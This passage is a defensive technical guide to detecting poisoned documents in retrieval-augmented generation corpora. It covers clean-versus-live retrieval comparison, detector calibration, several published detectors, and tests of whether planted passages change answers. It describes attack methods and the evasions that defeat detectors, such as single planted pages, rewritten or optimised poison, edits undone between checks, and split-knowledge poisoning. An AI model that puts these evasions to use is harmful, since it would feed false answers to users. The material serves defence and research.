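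Noise also depends on rank. In one configuration that *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) tested, the first 40 results stayed the same across eight runs for 99.7 percent of queries, but the full top 100 stayed the same for only 36 percent. A system that retrieves five documents directly may therefore have little noise. One that reranks 100 candidates could have more, because the reranker can move an unstable candidate to the top.

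Exact search removes the noise from the index. Even 3,200 probes on 2.7 million documents should take only seconds on a modern graphics card. But users get the approximate results, so the operator should also compare exact search with the production search on the live corpus. If a document appears only in the exact results, the production index may no longer be able to reach it.

### Edited documents

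Editing a document is equivalent to deleting the old version and adding a new one. The proof therefore still holds, as long as the operator identifies documents by a hash of their text, so that an edited version counts as new.

An edit can also bring an unaltered document into the results. Suppose an attacker rewrites D3 so that its score falls from 0.77 to 0.60, and the document ranked sixth in the clean results scores 0.70. That document moves into fifth place. If D3 held the correct answer and the replacement is out of date, the attacker has changed the evidence without getting any attacker text retrieved. The only new document in the results is genuine, so the operator also needs to check which documents dropped out.

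In *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied when ordinary edits affect retrieval. Their benchmark, CIPBench, covers 8,936 updates to 2,366 functions in ten software projects. The queries come from bug reports and feature requests, and the correct results are the functions associated with each one. They counted an edit history as having an effect if, for some query, it changed which of the correct functions were in the top ten. This definition excludes changes in the top ten that affected only other functions.

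The effect depended on how far a function's embedding moved and how often searches already retrieved the function. Among functions that moved more than their project's median and were already in the top ten for at least three queries, 23 to 56 percent had an effect, depending on the project. Seven projects also had functions that moved less and were in no query's top ten. None of these functions had an effect in six of those projects, and 12 percent did in the other.

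Small movements can matter when a document is near the threshold. In the Flask project, edits that moved two functions by cosine distances of only 0.055 and 0.019 reduced the share of correct functions retrieved for the affected queries from 100 to 50 percent. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, and it makes movements look smaller than they are. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine distance of δ can change a score by as much as

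√(2δ)

At a distance of 0.019, a score can change by at most 0.19, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place in the worked example. The tax edit that Patil tested had a distance of 0.0002, so it could change a score by at most 0.02.

Small edits can also accumulate. One Flask function moved by 0.177 over four updates, although no single update moved it by more than 0.112. The associated query eventually lost its only correct result. This is another reason to keep older references for comparison.

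Which edits affect retrieval also depends on the embedding model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurements with two other models, they got similar rankings of how far the functions moved. But the sets of functions whose edits affected retrieval had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23 with the original sets, so an operator can't rely on another system's results to decide which edits are safe to ignore.

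Finally, developers sometimes undid their changes. In the aiohttp project, 28 of the 43 functions whose declarations had changed ended with exactly the same embedding as before, after developers changed type annotations and then restored them. An attacker could do the same by altering a page after one weekly comparison and restoring it before the next. Users would receive the altered text in between, but neither comparison would detect it. To catch this, the operator needs to record a hash every time a document changes, not only when the comparison runs.

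## Deciding which new documents are suspicious

A new document in the results is often a useful update. If the company really did raise its hotel limit to $400, the page announcing the change would enter the results just as the planted page did. So the comparison only produces a list of candidates, and the operator still has to decide which ones to investigate.

No published study appears to have measured how well the comparison works as a routine alarm on a production corpus, so operators have to use their own updates to find out how many harmless documents it flags. Published experiments are more useful for choosing a second check to run on the new documents.

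### Calibrating on harmless updates

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that a check flags. To control it, the operator collects updates that reviewers have already found harmless and scores them the same way as new documents. The score could be a document's largest margin over an entry threshold, divided by the spread of the clean scores for that probe. If the operator flags only documents that score above the 99th percentile of the harmless updates' scores, about 1 percent of similar updates should cause false alarms.

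A document with a high score is unusual but not necessarily hostile. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) points out that poisoned documents often lie very close to the target query, so a detector that uses only embeddings can confuse them with relevant clean ones.

The limit for flagging a document should depend on its topic. Where the corpus has little material on a subject, entry thresholds are low and any harmless page about it clears them easily. Suppose harmless updates to the travel pages rarely clear the entry threshold by more than 1.5 times the spread, while pages about newly launched products usually clear it by twice the spread. A single limit of 1.5 would flag most of the product pages. Checks for rare words have a similar problem. Thornton notes that words such as "bypass" and "exfiltration" are rare in general collections but common in collections about computer security,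 so these checks are less useful there.

Sources differ too. An automatic feed may add hundreds of similar notices a day, while the legal department adds one long page a month. As with the labels in the clean corpus, a document's source should be taken from the authenticated channel and its topic from the probe. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) follow a similar rule in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a test of ten poisoning detectors, where nothing written in a document can affect which threshold applies to it.

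Splitting the updates into many groups leaves few examples in each. With only 20 harmless updates in a group, the strictest threshold the data can support is the highest of the 20 scores, and on average about 5 percent of future harmless updates (1 in 21) will exceed it. With 200 examples, the 99th percentile is roughly the second-highest score, and the true false-positive rate above it could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.8 percent. With 2,000 examples, the range narrows to about 0.6 to 1.5 percent. Merging small groups is better than setting a threshold from a handful of documents.

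The operator then tests the threshold on harmless updates that weren't used to set it. Dahal and Xiong, for example, set their detectors' thresholds on 500 clean queries and tested them on 200 others. For a live corpus, the test updates should come from a later period than the calibration updates, because the threshold must work on future documents. All the results for one document should also go in the same set. Otherwise a page that enters the results for 30 probes could appear in both the calibration and test sets, and the threshold would look more reliable than it is.

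Changes to the rest of the system can make a threshold out of date. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that scores the retrieved documents and the generated answer together. The detector needed a separate threshold for each language model, partly because a cautious opening such as "Based on the provided context" lowered the score even when the answer was correct. It also performed worse on a second dataset, which the researchers take as a sign that each subject area needs its own calibration.

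An operator with few reviewed updates can start with the test described earlier, which removes 1 percent of the clean documents and adds them back. Any of these documents that enters the results is a harmless new entrant. However, these are ordinary old documents, while a real update often contradicts an existing page, as poison does. Published tests have the same weakness. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that their experiments do not test whether a detector can tell poison from a legitimate correction.

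### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a comparison turns up 1,000 new entrants, 10 of them poisoned, and a second check catches 90 percent of poisoned documents. The share of flagged documents that are actually poisoned, called the precision, depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Poisoned documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
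| 5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

In general, if π is the share of new entrants that are poisoned, t is the share of poison the check catches and f is its false-positive rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Harmless documents outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1 in this example, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If only one of the 1,000 new entrants were poisoned, precision at a 1 percent false-positive rate would fall from 48 percent to about 8 percent. Most corpora probably contain no poisoned documents in most weeks, so every alarm in those weeks would be false.

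A precision of 15 percent can still be useful. At two minutes per document, reading all 1,000 new entrants would take 33 hours, while reading the roughly 59 flagged ones would take about two. But one of the ten poisoned documents is among the 941 that nobody reads.

Adding more checks doesn't always improve detection. If the operator flags a document whenever any of three checks does, and each has a 1 percent false-positive rate, the combined rate can be as high as 3 percent. Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alarms but misses poisoned documents that only one check can detect. This matters for the three checks below because they look for different signs of poisoning.

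### DRS: distance from the clean documents

Directional relative shift (DRS) is used to find documents whose embeddings differ from those of clean documents in an unusual direction. Clean documents' embeddings vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a document that moves far in a direction where they hardly vary is suspicious, even if the total distance is small. The operator measures this shift for a set of clean documents and flags any new document whose shift exceeds the 99th percentile of that set.

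Xian and colleagues used a related score, the Mahalanobis distance:

s(d) = (E(d) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (E(d) − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the clean documents' embeddings and Σ is the covariance matrix of those embeddings, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A shift of 0.05 in the first direction is half a standard deviation and adds 0.25 to the score. The same shift in the second direction is five standard deviations and adds 25.

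This method's reference set consists of clean documents associated with the queries the operator wants to protect. An operator who has reviewed the clean results for the probe queries already has such a set. Xian and colleagues flagged anything above the set's 95th percentile. They found near-perfect detection in almost all their tests and caught more than 95 percent of PoisonedRAG's texts. But a 95th-percentile threshold implies a false-positive rate of about 5 percent, which gave a precision of 15 percent in the example above.

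DRS did much worse when Kumar and Sahaym tested it on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. They planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question and ran each detector on the ten highest-ranked documents for 40 test questions per collection.

| Collection | Poisoned documents flagged by DRS | Harmless documents flagged by DRS |
|---|---|---|
| General (Natural Questions) | 14.6% | 15.4% |
| Medical | 30.0% | 3.5% |
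| Financial | 16.7% | 9.4% |
| Legal | 18.4% | 12.8% |

On the general collection, DRS flagged harmless documents slightly more often than poisoned ones, so its flags did not help identify poison. It did best on the medical collection but still missed 70 percent of the poisoned documents there.

The two studies used different scores, retrievers and planted texts, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The choice of reference documents may also explain part of the gap. Xian and colleagues drew theirs from the queries they wanted to protect, while Kumar and Sahaym fitted DRS on the results for 20 other questions. If this difference matters, a reference set built from one topic's probes will be of little use for another topic.

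DRS also fails when the reference set is too small. In an earlier version of the test, Kumar and Sahaym fitted DRS on 199 clean documents, although the embeddings had 384 dimensions. A set of 199 points can vary in at most 198 directions, so at least 186 directions appeared to have no variation. Almost any new document differs a little from the clean ones along some of those directions. With a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of harmless documents, DRS flagged 94.5 percent of them on the medical collection and 98.5 percent on the general one.

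Xian and colleagues reduced this problem by adding some variance to every direction:

Σ = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/n)I

S is the covariance measured from the sample, Tr(S)/n is its average variance over the n dimensions, I is the identity matrix, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much to add. Using more documents is a better remedy. The 4,000 passages that an operator could review for 200 probes would be enough for embeddings of a few hundred dimensions, if the passages are spread over the topics in use.

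No distance check can catch an edit that barely moves the embedding, such as the altered tax deduction that Patil tested.

### CleanBase: groups of unusually similar documents

An attacker who plants several documents for one question tends to make them alike, because they all have to match that question and support the same false answer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, search for such groups in three steps:

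1. Connect each document to the ten others whose embeddings are most similar to its own.
2. Take a random half of these connections, calculate the mean and standard deviation of their similarities, and keep only connections more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.
3. Flag every document that belongs to a clique, a group of at least three documents that are all connected to one another.

The second step is essential because ordinary documents about the same subject also form groups. Without this step, the method flagged more than 99 percent of harmless documents on both collections where the researchers tested this.

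Across six public collections, CleanBase flagged an average of 1.9 percent of harmless documents. How much poison it missed depended on the attack:

| Attack | Poison missed, average of six collections | Poison missed, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE (Ben-Tov and Sharif) | 0% | 0% |
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Phantom (Chaudhari and colleagues) | 16.5% | 19.9% |
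| PoisonedRAG, with the retriever's parameters | 34.2% | 72.6% |

The last attack fits each text to the question separately, so its texts resemble one another less.

Even a false-positive rate below 2 percent is a serious problem when the check covers a whole corpus. On Natural Questions, CleanBase flagged 1.8 percent of 2.68 million harmless documents, or about 48,000. It also caught about 450 of the 500 texts planted in the version of PoisonedRAG where the attacker has no access to the retriever, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents were poisoned. If the operator compares clean and live retrieval first and then looks only at groups that contain a new entrant, there may be a few dozen false alarms to read.

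Jin and colleagues removed every flagged document. This cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, from 97 to 6 percent. The share of ordinary questions for which the system retrieved a correct document fell only from an average of 66.0 percent to 65.7 percent. These collections contain many overlapping documents, so losing one rarely matters. The researchers also wrote questions about documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. For these questions, the share of correct documents retrieved fell from 93.8 to 85.0 percent. Automatic removal is riskier in a company corpus, where only one page may give the hotel limit.

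CleanBase's miss rate also depends heavily on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6 percent of the planted texts with the version of Contriever used in the main tests, 41.6 percent with the original Contriever, and 92.6 percent with ANCE, another common model. Before relying on the method, an operator can test it with their own embedding model by planting groups of harmless documents in a copy of the corpus.

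The clearest gap is that one or two poisoned documents can't form a clique. On FiQA, a collection of financial texts, cutting the number of planted texts per question from five to two lowered the attack's success rate only from 42 to 29 percent, and CleanBase gave no protection against the smaller group. Attackers can also evade CleanBase by making their documents less alike. It missed an average of 20 percent of planted texts when a language model rewrote them to be as different as possible, and 96 percent when an attacker who knew the detector's details optimised them to avoid it. These changes weakened the attacks a little. Without any defence, the optimised texts succeeded on 38.7 percent of questions on average, compared with 48.8 percent for the originals.

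Harmless updates can form groups too. If a department publishes the same travel notice for five offices, the five pages will probably be similar enough to form a clique. Calibrating by source would show that such groups are normal for that department.

### BiRD: searching backwards from a document

*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses each retrieved document as a query and checks what it retrieves. A genuine page usually covers more than the question, so it also retrieves documents that have little to do with the question. A planted text fitted to the question acts almost like a copy of it and retrieves a similar list. If there are several planted texts, they also retrieve each other.

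For a query q, the method first retrieves the top 20 documents. It then searches with each of these documents in turn and compares the resulting list with the query's own, using Spearman's correlation, ρ. This is 1 when the documents that appear in both lists are in the same order and −1 when they are in opposite order. The document's score is

S(d) = sim(q, d) / (1 − ρ)

and BiRD removes documents that score above 2.5. For a document with a similarity of 0.8 to the query, a correlation of 0.2 gives a score of 1.0, so the document stays. A correlation of 0.75 gives 3.2, and BiRD removes it.

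The tests covered 27 combinations of dataset, retriever and language model, with five PoisonedRAG texts per question. The attack succeeded on 75 to 95 percent of questions without a defence and on 6 to 51 percent with BiRD. The best result was for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions with ANCE as the retriever, where the attack's success rate fell from 93 to 6 percent and correct answers rose from 16 to 71 percent.

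BiRD also removed useful documents. When there was no attack, the share of correct answers fell in 26 of the 27 combinations, by an average of 11 percentage points and as many as 22. That is a large loss for a filter that runs on every question, since most questions aren't attacked. BiRD would do less harm as a second check on new entrants, because a person could read the flagged documents before removing any.

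It had little effect on prompt injection, in which the planted text contains instructions for the model. That attack's success rate rose or fell by at most 7 points.

The score has two weak points that an operator should check. If the two lists share only two documents, in the same order, ρ is 1 and the score is infinite, even though two documents provide very little evidence. Requiring a larger overlap would avoid this. The threshold also depends on the scale of the similarities, and some retrievers use dot products well above 1. For MedCPT, a medical retriever, Xian and colleagues measured values of about 65 between queries and clean documents, so most documents would exceed a threshold of 2.5 without any sign of poisoning.

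The measure used to compare the lists also matters. In one setting, the attack succeeded on 24 percent of questions when BiRD used Spearman's correlation, 37 percent with Jaccard overlap and 88 percent with RBO, compared with 93 percent with no defence. A threshold that suits one measure may not suit another, so this doesn't prove that RBO is useless for the purpose.

A single planted document should be harder for BiRD to detect than a group, since it has no companions to appear near the top of both lists. A legitimate page written to answer one common question may look suspicious because, like a planted document, it nearly repeats the question. Gao and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold with samples of poison from known attacks. Harmless updates are also needed to measure how many legitimate pages the threshold would flag.

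### Intended and actual false-positive rates

A detector's operating point is the threshold at which it actually runs, together with the error rates that result. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning and found that 12 reported no false-positive rate at that threshold. They then measured the rates themselves for several kinds of check:

| What the check looks for | Intended rate | Actual rate, average | Lowest and highest of the four collections |
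|---|---|---|---|
| Text that a language model finds improbable | 1% | 0.3% | 0–0.5% |
| Uneven fluency within a text, or unusual similarity to the query | 10% | 9.8% | 6.5–11.5% |
| Shift from the clean embeddings (DRS) | 1% | 10.3% | 3.5–15.4% |
| Clusters of similar texts (TrustRAG, first stage) | None set | 24.4% | 1.4–66.5% |
| Clusters and shared terms (RAGDefender) | None set | 5.7% | 2.5–11.9% |
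| Near-duplicates | None set | 3.9% | 0–15.0% |
| Contradictions between retrieved texts | None set | 42.0% | 18.5–53.2% |

DRS flagged ten times as many harmless documents as intended. In the example with 1,000 new entrants, that would mean 102 false alarms instead of 10. DRS caught far less than 90 percent of the poison here, but even if it caught that much, its precision would be 8 percent instead of 48.

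The likely reason is that the calibration documents differed from the test documents. Kumar and Sahaym correctly set the threshold with documents held out from the fit, but all the calibration documents came from the top 50 results for the same 20 questions, while the test used the top 10 results for other questions. Holding out documents is therefore not enough if they come from the same questions, topics or period as the rest.

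False positive rates vary between collections, which is another reason to calibrate by topic. With the same settings, the first stage of TrustRAG flagged 1.4 percent of harmless medical documents and 66.5 percent of harmless financial ones. An operator who tested it only on medical texts would not have discovered the high rate on financial ones.

A contradiction check is particularly unsuitable for telling updates from poison. It flagged 42 percent of harmless documents in tests that included planted texts but no genuine updates. Updates often contradict the pages they replace, so they would probably cause more false alarms.

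A check with a low false-positive rate can still miss attacks. The check for improbable text flagged almost no harmless documents, but it missed every planted text on the general collection. The planted texts in these tests contained the target question word for word, and some of the checks do much worse when the question is left out.

All these measurements come from small collections with one retriever, and Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented most of the detectors, so the exact rates will not carry over to another system. But operators should expect the actual rate to differ from the intended one by about this much until a test on their own updates shows otherwise.

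### One poisoned document or five

Some detectors use only the scores in the live results. Dahal and Xiong tested two, one based on the gap between scores and the other on their spread. They set both to flag 1 percent of clean queries, and the system refused to answer when a detector flagged the results. Each row of the table covers 100 questions and shows how many of the answers containing the attacker's target each detector would have stopped.

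| Dataset | Poisoned passages per question | Answers with the attacker's target | Stopped by score gap | Stopped by score spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 32 | 36 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 1 | 1 |

With one poisoned passage on HotpotQA, both detectors stopped 59 of 60 such answers. With five, they stopped none of 96. The score-gap detector failed in the same way when the researchers changed the language model to Mistral-7B, stopping 78 of 80 answers with one poisoned passage and none of 100 with five. Changing how the system encoded passages and calculated similarity did not prevent the failure.

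For example, suppose the clean scores for a question run from 0.81 down to 0.77. A single planted passage that scores 0.95 stands out because the next score is 0.14 lower. If five planted passages score between 0.92 and 0.95, the list looks as even as the clean one. The scores are all higher than before, but a detector that measures only gaps or spread doesn't compare them with the clean scores.

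The clean–live comparison does have that record. When five new documents replace the whole top five, the two lists share no documents, so their Jaccard overlap is zero. The comparison therefore gives its strongest signal in the case where the score detectors fail. This case is also common in published attacks. When Kumar and Sahaym retrieved PoisonedRAG's texts for Natural Questions with Contriever, all five results were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions.

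Zero overlap is very unlikely after a small amount of ordinary growth. If new documents make up 1 percent of the corpus and resemble the old ones, the chance that five independent results are all new is one in ten billion (0.01⁵). Real updates are not independent, since staff may rewrite a whole manual or replace every page about a product on the same day. But such an update should leave a record of who made it and which old pages it replaced. If the old pages are all still there and unchanged, but five new ones outrank them for a question about payments, someone should investigate immediately.

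With one planted document, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67, the same as for any single harmless update, so the comparison shows only that the document is new. A score gap can then help to decide which new documents to read first, although on Natural Questions it missed about half of the successful attacks.

### What to do with a flagged document

An operator can quarantine a flagged document, have someone review it, rerun the comparison without it, or release it. Quarantine keeps the document out of users' results while preserving the file and its history for investigation. Whether it is justified before anyone has read the document depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If missing a poisoned document costs c times as much as withholding a harmless one, a standard rule that Kumar and Sahaym use is to block a document when its probability of being poisoned is at least

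1 / (1 + c)

In the base-rate example, a flagged document has a 15 percent chance of being poisoned when the check has a 5 percent false-positive rate. Quarantine is then worthwhile if a miss does at least 5.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to justify for payment details or drug doses, but harder for low-stakes content such as a canteen menu. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the chance is 48 percent, and a miss need only be about as harmful as a false alarm.

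Quarantine can also do harm. It may withhold an urgent safety correction, and an attacker may try to get honest documents flagged for that reason. It can also leave the model with no documents. When poison filled most of the results, the first stage of TrustRAG removed every document for 84 of 100 questions. The operator should decide in advance whether the system will then use the clean results, with a warning that they may be out of date, or decline to answer.

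Reviewers should start with the documents that could do the most damage. They need to see the new document, the channel it came through, the probes it entered and the documents it displaced. For the hotel page, the displaced travel policy is the most useful item, because its limit differs from the new page's. The reviewer should then check with the policy's owner, using contact details from somewhere other than the new page. Automated checks can find clear signs of manipulation, such as instructions addressed to the language model, more easily than changed facts. In one test, Giri and colleagues detected all 15 samples with added instructions but none of the 15 with only swapped names or numbers.

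Reviewers should also read a few documents that no check flagged, though a small sample gives little information about how many poisoned documents the checks miss. In the example, one poisoned document remains among 941 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 100 has only about an 11 percent chance of including it. Planting labelled test documents in a copy of the corpus gives a better estimate.

Rerunning the affected probes without the suspicious document shows which documents take its place. One of these may be another hostile page that had ranked just below the cut-off, as document B did in the earlier example. If several new documents entered together, the operator should remove them as a group and then add them back one at a time. Each rerun should include the answers as well as the rankings.

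A document that passes review can return to the live corpus, with a note of who approved it and why. It should not enter the clean corpus without separate approval, but it should join the harmless updates used for the next calibration. Leaving out documents that caused false alarms would remove the highest harmless scores each time. If the top 1 percent were missing from one round, the next 99th-percentile threshold would flag about 2 percent of similar updates, and false alarms would keep increasing with every round.

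## Checking whether changed retrieval changes the answer

A new document in the results matters to users only if it changes the system's answer. To check this, the operator has to generate one answer from the clean results and another from the live results, then compare them.

### Why the same change can do nothing or everything

A poisoned document may not change a model's answer because the model can already answer correctly without it. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen systems on questions that each system had answered correctly without documents. They edited one statement in a relevant passage to support a wrong answer. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time when the prompt let it rely on its own knowledge, and 20 percent of the time when the prompt told it to treat the documents as the main source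 of truth. For Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 26 and 38 percent.

This resistance has limits. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 abandoned most of its correct medical answers when shown genuine but outdated guidance, which may be more convincing than an edited sentence. Models also don't learn a private company's hotel limit in training, so they have no correct figure to compare with a false one.

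Whether a planted passage changes the answer also depends on the other retrieved passages. Dahal and Xiong planted one passage per question for 100 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's target appeared in 10 of 21 answers when all the supporting evidence was in the results, in 31 of 57 when some of it was, and in 19 of 22 when none was. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) likewise found that the damage depended on how many agreeing poisoned passages reached the model, not just on their share of the corpus.

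Models also differ in how often attacks succeed against them. When Thornton ran 15 attack scenarios against five models, 7 succeeded against GPT-5.3 and 14 against Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to estimate precise rates, but the gap is a good reason to run the check on the production model.

A small change in retrieval can also reverse an answer, most obviously when the one document that drops out contained the evidence. Passage order can matter too. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same five passages in different orders and found that the answers varied substantially, even when the passage with the correct answer always came first. A harmless new document could therefore change an answer just by moving the other passages. To test for this, the operator can put the new document in the place of the one it displaced and keep the rest in the same positions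 as in the clean retrieval. If this restores the clean answer, the order was at least part of the cause.

### The procedure

1. For each probe whose results changed, save the clean and live passages in order.
2. Generate an answer from each saved list with the production model, prompt and decoding settings (the rules for choosing each next token).
3. Repeat both several times to measure random variation.
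4. If the answers differ by more than that variation, remove the suspect passages from the live list. Keep the rest in the same order, add nothing in their place, and generate again.
5. Compare the answers by meaning, since "$400" and "up to 400 dollars a night" are the same answer.

For the hotel question, the results might be:

| Passages given to the model | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Clean: FAQ, booking guide, travel policy | $180 |
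| Live: planted page, FAQ, booking guide | $400 |
| Live without the planted page: FAQ, booking guide | No limit found |
| Clean plus the planted page: all four | Depends on the model |

The third row shows that the $400 came from the planted page. The answer doesn't return to $180, because the planted page had pushed out the travel policy. If the operator filled the empty place, the policy would return, and the new answer would reflect both its return and the planted page's removal. Filling the place still helps predict what users would see after the planted page is deleted.

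The fourth row distinguishes two ways the attack could work. If the model answers $180 when it has both pages, the attack worked by displacing the policy from the retrieved results. If the model answers $400, it followed the false page even though it also had the real one.

Dahal and Xiong ran removal tests of this kind. With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, 90 of 100 answers contained the attacker's target when the clean answer had not. Removing the planted passages eliminated the target from 87 of them. On HotpotQA, 79 answers newly contained the target, and removal eliminated it from 74. All five retrieved passages there were planted, so removal left the model with no documents, and the other five answers still contained the target. Clean retrieval matters as a baseline because the target can appear without any planted passages. With one planted passage on HotpotQA,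 60 answers contained the target, but 14 of those questions had the target in their clean answers too.

### Random variation

The same prompt can produce different answers even when a model's temperature is set to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next token. Servers process several prompts together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one fixed prompt gave the same output alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the output differed from token 58 onwards.

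Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured this effect on small models in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. Moving from single prompts to batches of 32 changed only 0.19 percent of one model's token choices. But one changed token can alter everything after it, and 53.8 percent of a model's outputs on a set of maths problems differed somewhere. Many of these differences are probably only in wording.

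Before attributing differences to the batch, the researchers ran every prompt twice under identical conditions, as an identity control. The results never differed. An operator who repeats a prompt in exactly the same batch may therefore see no variation even if users would. The repeats should use the range of batch sizes found in production and cover both the clean and the live prompts, because the effect depends on prompt length. For one model, batches of 8 and 16 changed the scores of the leading tokens at about 54 percent of steps with 384-token inputs, but at none with 512-token inputs.

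The number of repeats depends on how unstable the answers are. Suppose the new document has no effect and the model wavers between two answers, giving the first with probability p. The chance that m clean runs all give one answer and m live runs all give the other is

2 × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ

In the worst case, where p is 0.5, this is 12.5 percent for two runs each and 0.2 percent for five runs each. Across 200 such probes, two runs each would produce about 25 false changes, and five runs each would produce fewer than one.

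Requiring every run to agree would miss poison that works only some of the time, so the operator should also compare how often the false answer appears in clean and live runs. If it appears in none of 10 clean runs and 3 of 10 live runs, the chance of all three falling on the live side by luck is about 10 percent. With none of 20 clean runs and 6 of 20 live runs, the chance of all six doing so is about 1 percent.

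### Testing a defence under four conditions

In a controlled test, the operator may also want to know whether a defence protects the answers. Dahal and Xiong generate four answers to each question, with clean or poisoned retrieval and with the defence off or on. The question, the attacker's target, the model and the decoding settings stay the same. Let r be the share of answers that count as giving the target:

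| Retrieval | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | r_c0 | r_c1 |
| Poisoned | r_p0 | r_p1 |

Under poisoned retrieval, prevention (P) is the share of all questions where the answer gives the target with the defence off but not with it on. Introduction (J) is the share where the opposite happens. The net reduction is

N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1

Many evaluations report only the share of successful attacks that the defence stopped, P / r_p0, which leaves out any it introduced. The change under clean retrieval is

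H = r_c1 − r_c0

A positive H means that the defence produces more target answers even when nobody has poisoned the results.

They tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, one of several defences, which filters suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the rest and its own knowledge. An answer counted as a target answer if it contained the target's text. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20 others. The total stayed at 60 out of 100, so N was zero, although the defence had stopped a third of the successful attacks. With five planted passages, it prevented 65 and introduced 1, which cut the total from 96 to 32.

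Adding N and H gives the defence's effect on the gap between poisoned and clean retrieval. This sum can mislead because the gap also narrows when clean retrieval produces more target answers. For TrustRAG with one planted passage, the sum was 12 points because clean retrieval produced 29 target answers instead of 17, while poisoned retrieval produced as many as before.

### Mentioning a false claim and endorsing it

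Searching for the target's text takes little compute, but it counts any mention as a success for the attacker. Suppose the assistant replies, "One page gives a limit of $400, but the travel policy sets it at $180." The search would count this as a success even though the answer rejects the false figure. TrustRAG tends to produce answers like this because it has the model weigh conflicting evidence at length. On ordinary questions, its median answer was about 170 words.

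In the HotpotQA answers that changed, the text search counted 20 cases where TrustRAG prevented the target answer and 20 where it introduced it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 cases counted as introductions, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. TrustRAG therefore prevented 10 more target answers than it introduced.

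They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, endorsements fell from 35 without a defence to 11 with TrustRAG. On Natural Questions, which defence looked better depended on the scoring method. The text search found 46 target answers with TrustRAG and 42 with KeywordAgg, a defence that answers from each passage separately and combines the results. The judge found 7 with TrustRAG and 20 with KeywordAgg.

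One simple defence, adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, did harm by both methods. The number of HotpotQA answers that mentioned the target rose from 60 to 72, and the number that endorsed it rose from 35 to 61.

In a check of 95 answers, which deliberately included many difficult ones, the judge marked 26 as uncertain and agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the other 69. Uncertain answers need their own category, because counting them as safe would make the defence look better. TrustRAG had 10 uncertain answers on HotpotQA, so the true number of endorsements could be anywhere from 11 to 21, even if the judge's other labels were all correct. The judge also could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to ordinary HotpotQA questions were correct, so these results don't show whether the defence makes normal answers worse.

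Zhou and colleagues used a stricter text search, which counts an answer as wrong only if it contains the false answer and not the true one. The search agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a balanced sample of 450 answers. The prompts asked for short replies, which helped. The search would handle the hotel reply above correctly, but it would miss "The limit is now $400, not $180," which contains both answers.

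During monitoring, the operator doesn't know what text the attacker wants in the answer, so they can't search for it. Monitoring instead compares the live answer with the clean answer, and a person reads any live answer that contradicts the clean one.

### When the false answer needs two passages

A planted passage can also cause a false answer without containing it. Suppose a genuine policy sets a $400 limit for trips in "zone C", and a planted page wrongly puts an ordinary city in that zone. If an employee asks about the limit for that city, the system may answer $400, although the planted page mentions no amount and the genuine policy is correct.

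Dahal and Xiong call this split knowledge and tested it with 311 HotpotQA questions. Let A be the legitimate passage, B the planted one and O the other retrieved passages. They generated answers from A + B + O, A + O, B + O and O alone. A case is strict if the false target answer appears only with A + B + O, which means it needs both A and B.

| Retriever and model | Answers with the target | New compared with clean retrieval | Planted passage enough alone | Strict cases |
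|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 27 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 18 | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 18 | 16 | 14 | 0 |

Strict cases were rare, partly because they required retrieval to return both passages, which happened for only 149 questions with Contriever. Most of the apparent successes didn't need the legitimate passage. There were no strict cases with the larger model, which is encouraging, but the test used only one attack and one dataset.

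A removal test can give misleading results in these cases. Removing either A or B makes the false answer disappear, so testing every passage would flag the genuine policy (A) as well as the planted page (B). Comparing the clean and live results resolves this if A was already in the clean results, because only B is new.

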